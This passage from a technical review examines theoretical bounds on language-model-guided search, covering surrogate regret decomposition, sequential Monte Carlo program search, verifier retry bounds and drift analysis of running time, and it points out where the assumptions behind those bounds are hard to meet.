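Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, take a different approach in which the language model only proposes. A separate statistical model, called a surrogate, predicts each proposal's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then favours proposals whose prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty is high. After T evaluations, with high probability, the average regret is at most the sum of three terms:

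1. **Coverage**, the average of L × rₜ^χ. Here rₜ is the distance from the optimum to the nearest design that the language model could write in round t, and L and χ convert distance into lost score.
2. **Learning**, the surrogate's remaining error, which shrinks as T grows if the scores have enough structure.
3. **Sampling**, the average of ζₜ + ln(1/(ρₜκₜ))/η. Here κₜ is the probability that the language model writes a design within ζₜ of the most promising one, η sets how strongly the search favours promising designs, and ρₜ is a small allowance for bad luck.

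The coverage term measures the risk that the model never writes anything near the optimum. If L and χ are both 1 and the nearest reachable design is always 0.2 from the optimum, the bound never drops below 0.2, however many experiments the search runs.

But any model that samples without truncation could in principle write any design, so r is zero and the coverage term vanishes. The remaining difficulty is that κ can be extremely small. If the model writes a promising design 1% of the time (κ = 0.01), with ρ = 0.0005 and η = 100, the logarithmic term adds only 0.12. If κ is 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, the logarithm is about 1,090, and η would have to exceed 10,000 to reduce the term to about 0.1.

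That number of evaluations looks manageable, but the theorem assumes that the search can sample exactly from the tilted distribution. The published algorithm instead picks from a limited pool of proposals drawn from the language model, and that pool would almost never contain a design with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The theorem's count also excludes the model calls needed to find a design worth evaluating.

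The bound also requires the surrogate's stated uncertainty to cover its actual error on every possible design at once. *AutoAdapt* (2026), which uses a language model's guesses to guide a similar statistical search, calculates that when this fails, an uncorrected bias of B adds up to 2B to the regret at every step. If the guesses are off by a constant 0.05, the average regret could stay at 0.1 forever.

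### Bounds on the number of model calls

Two other papers bound the calls themselves. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEvolve*, treat program search as drawing samples from a target distribution in which a program x has weight

p(x) × exp(βR(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability that the model writes x from the task description alone, R(x) is its score, and β sets how much the score counts. The search raises β in stages. At each stage it copies the better programs and asks the model to revise them. It accepts every revision that scores higher and decides at random whether to accept each of the others.

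The theorem guarantees, with probability at least three quarters, that the average score of the final population is within a margin set by ε of the target's average. The number of calls this requires grows in proportion to β, to 1/(1 − ρ) and, for small ε, to 1/ε². The theorem gives no such guarantee for the best program.

The hard part of the problem is in ρ, which measures how slowly the influence of the starting program fades under repeated revision. Suppose the target gives half its weight to an optimum that any single revision reaches with probability at most e. After K revisions, a program has reached it with probability at most K × e, so the population cannot resemble the target until K is around 1/(4e). ρ therefore still depends on the tiny probability from the simple proof, and Jiang and colleagues assume a bound on ρ without measuring it. Their circle-packing test used two revisions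 per program at each stage by default.

The practical method also departs from the theorem in its acceptance rule. The exact rule requires the probabilities that the model will make each change and reverse it. Commercial services don't provide those probabilities, so Jiang and colleagues use only the scores. SMCEvolve still had the best result on nine of ten mathematical problems, using 128 to 192 calls compared with 200 for the other methods, though each result is the best of three runs. It stops automatically when β reaches its preset value, which doesn't show that it has found an optimum.

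*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) uses a much simpler setup, in which a language model works with a program verifier and each task passes through four stages before the verifier accepts the result. If every attempt clears its stage with probability at least δ, the expected number of attempts is at most 4/δ. The paper collects success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 from earlier work, which would mean about 5 to 11 attempts.

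However, an average success rate across many tasks does not establish a minimum success rate for each task. A rate of 0.79 could mean that every task succeeds 79% of the time, or that 79% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, the expected number of attempts on the remaining tasks is infinite. Repeating each task many times would show which case applies.

### Drift analysis

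All these bounds depend on quantities that are hard to measure. Drift analysis, the main tool for proving how long evolutionary algorithms take, needs only the average progress per step. Let d be the distance from the best candidate so far to the goal, such as the number of tests that a program still fails. If every step reduces d by at least c on average, whatever the history, then

expected number of steps ≤ d₀ / c,

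where d₀ is the starting distance. The total reduction can't exceed d₀, and every step before the goal contributes at least c on average, so there can't be more than d₀/c such steps on average.

This can make a bound small enough to be useful. Suppose a program fails ten tests and each call has a one in ten chance of fixing one more. The drift bound is 10/0.1 = 100 calls. A proof that relied on a single call fixing all ten tests would give a bound of ten billion calls, because the probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁰ if the fixes are independent.

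Progress usually slows near the goal, so assuming the slowest rate throughout gives a much looser bound than necessary. If each step removes on average at least a fraction δ of the remaining distance, and the smallest distance above zero is 1, the expected number of steps is at most (1 + ln d₀)/δ. With ten failing tests and δ = 5%, this bound is about 66 steps, compared with 200 from the simple formula. *Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary NAS for Multiclass Classification* (2025) uses this version to bound how long an evolutionary algorithm needs to find a good neural network design.

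Language models can now write such proofs. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), agents propose evolutionary algorithms and prove bounds on their running time in Lean. For one algorithm that works on strings of n bits, an agent proved an upper bound of 4(n + 1)(n + 2)² steps, but the algorithm actually takes about 0.68n². For 100 bits, the bound is 4.2 million steps and the actual running time is about 6,800. The extra factor of n came from one weak inequality in the drift calculation. For an algorithm of the same type, the agent later proved a bound of 4e(n + 1)(n + 2) steps, where e is 2.718. This is about 112,000 steps for 100 bits.

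Those algorithms flip random bits, so the agents could calculate the chance of progress exactly. Xing and colleagues point out that classical theory assumes this kind of random mutation, whereas a language model's changes reflect its training. For a language model, c would have to be measured. Recorded searches already contain the data, since Zhang and colleagues measured how often proposals improved on their parents. A researcher could set a target score, group past calls by how far the best candidate was from it, and estimate the average progress at each distance.

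*Signed Sensitivity of Expected Hitting Time to Mutation Rate* (2026) cites proofs that the mutation rate with the greatest expected progress per step does not always give the shortest running time. For example, if a program fails three tests, one kind of edit might fix two of them but leave a fault that takes 100 more model calls to fix. Another might fix only one but leave two that a single call can fix together. The search would finish much sooner with the second kind, even though its first edit makes less progress.

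A measured guarantee would also need a reliable estimate of the rate of progress at every distance. If 3 of 100 calls made progress at some distance, the estimated rate is 3%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is about 0.8%, so the bound for that stretch rises from 33 calls to about 120. If none of 100 calls made progress, the lower limit is zero, so there is no finite bound. Drift analysis could therefore support guarantees for kinds of problem that searches have already solved many times. For an open problem, nobody has yet observed the last step, so its probability has no measured lower limit.
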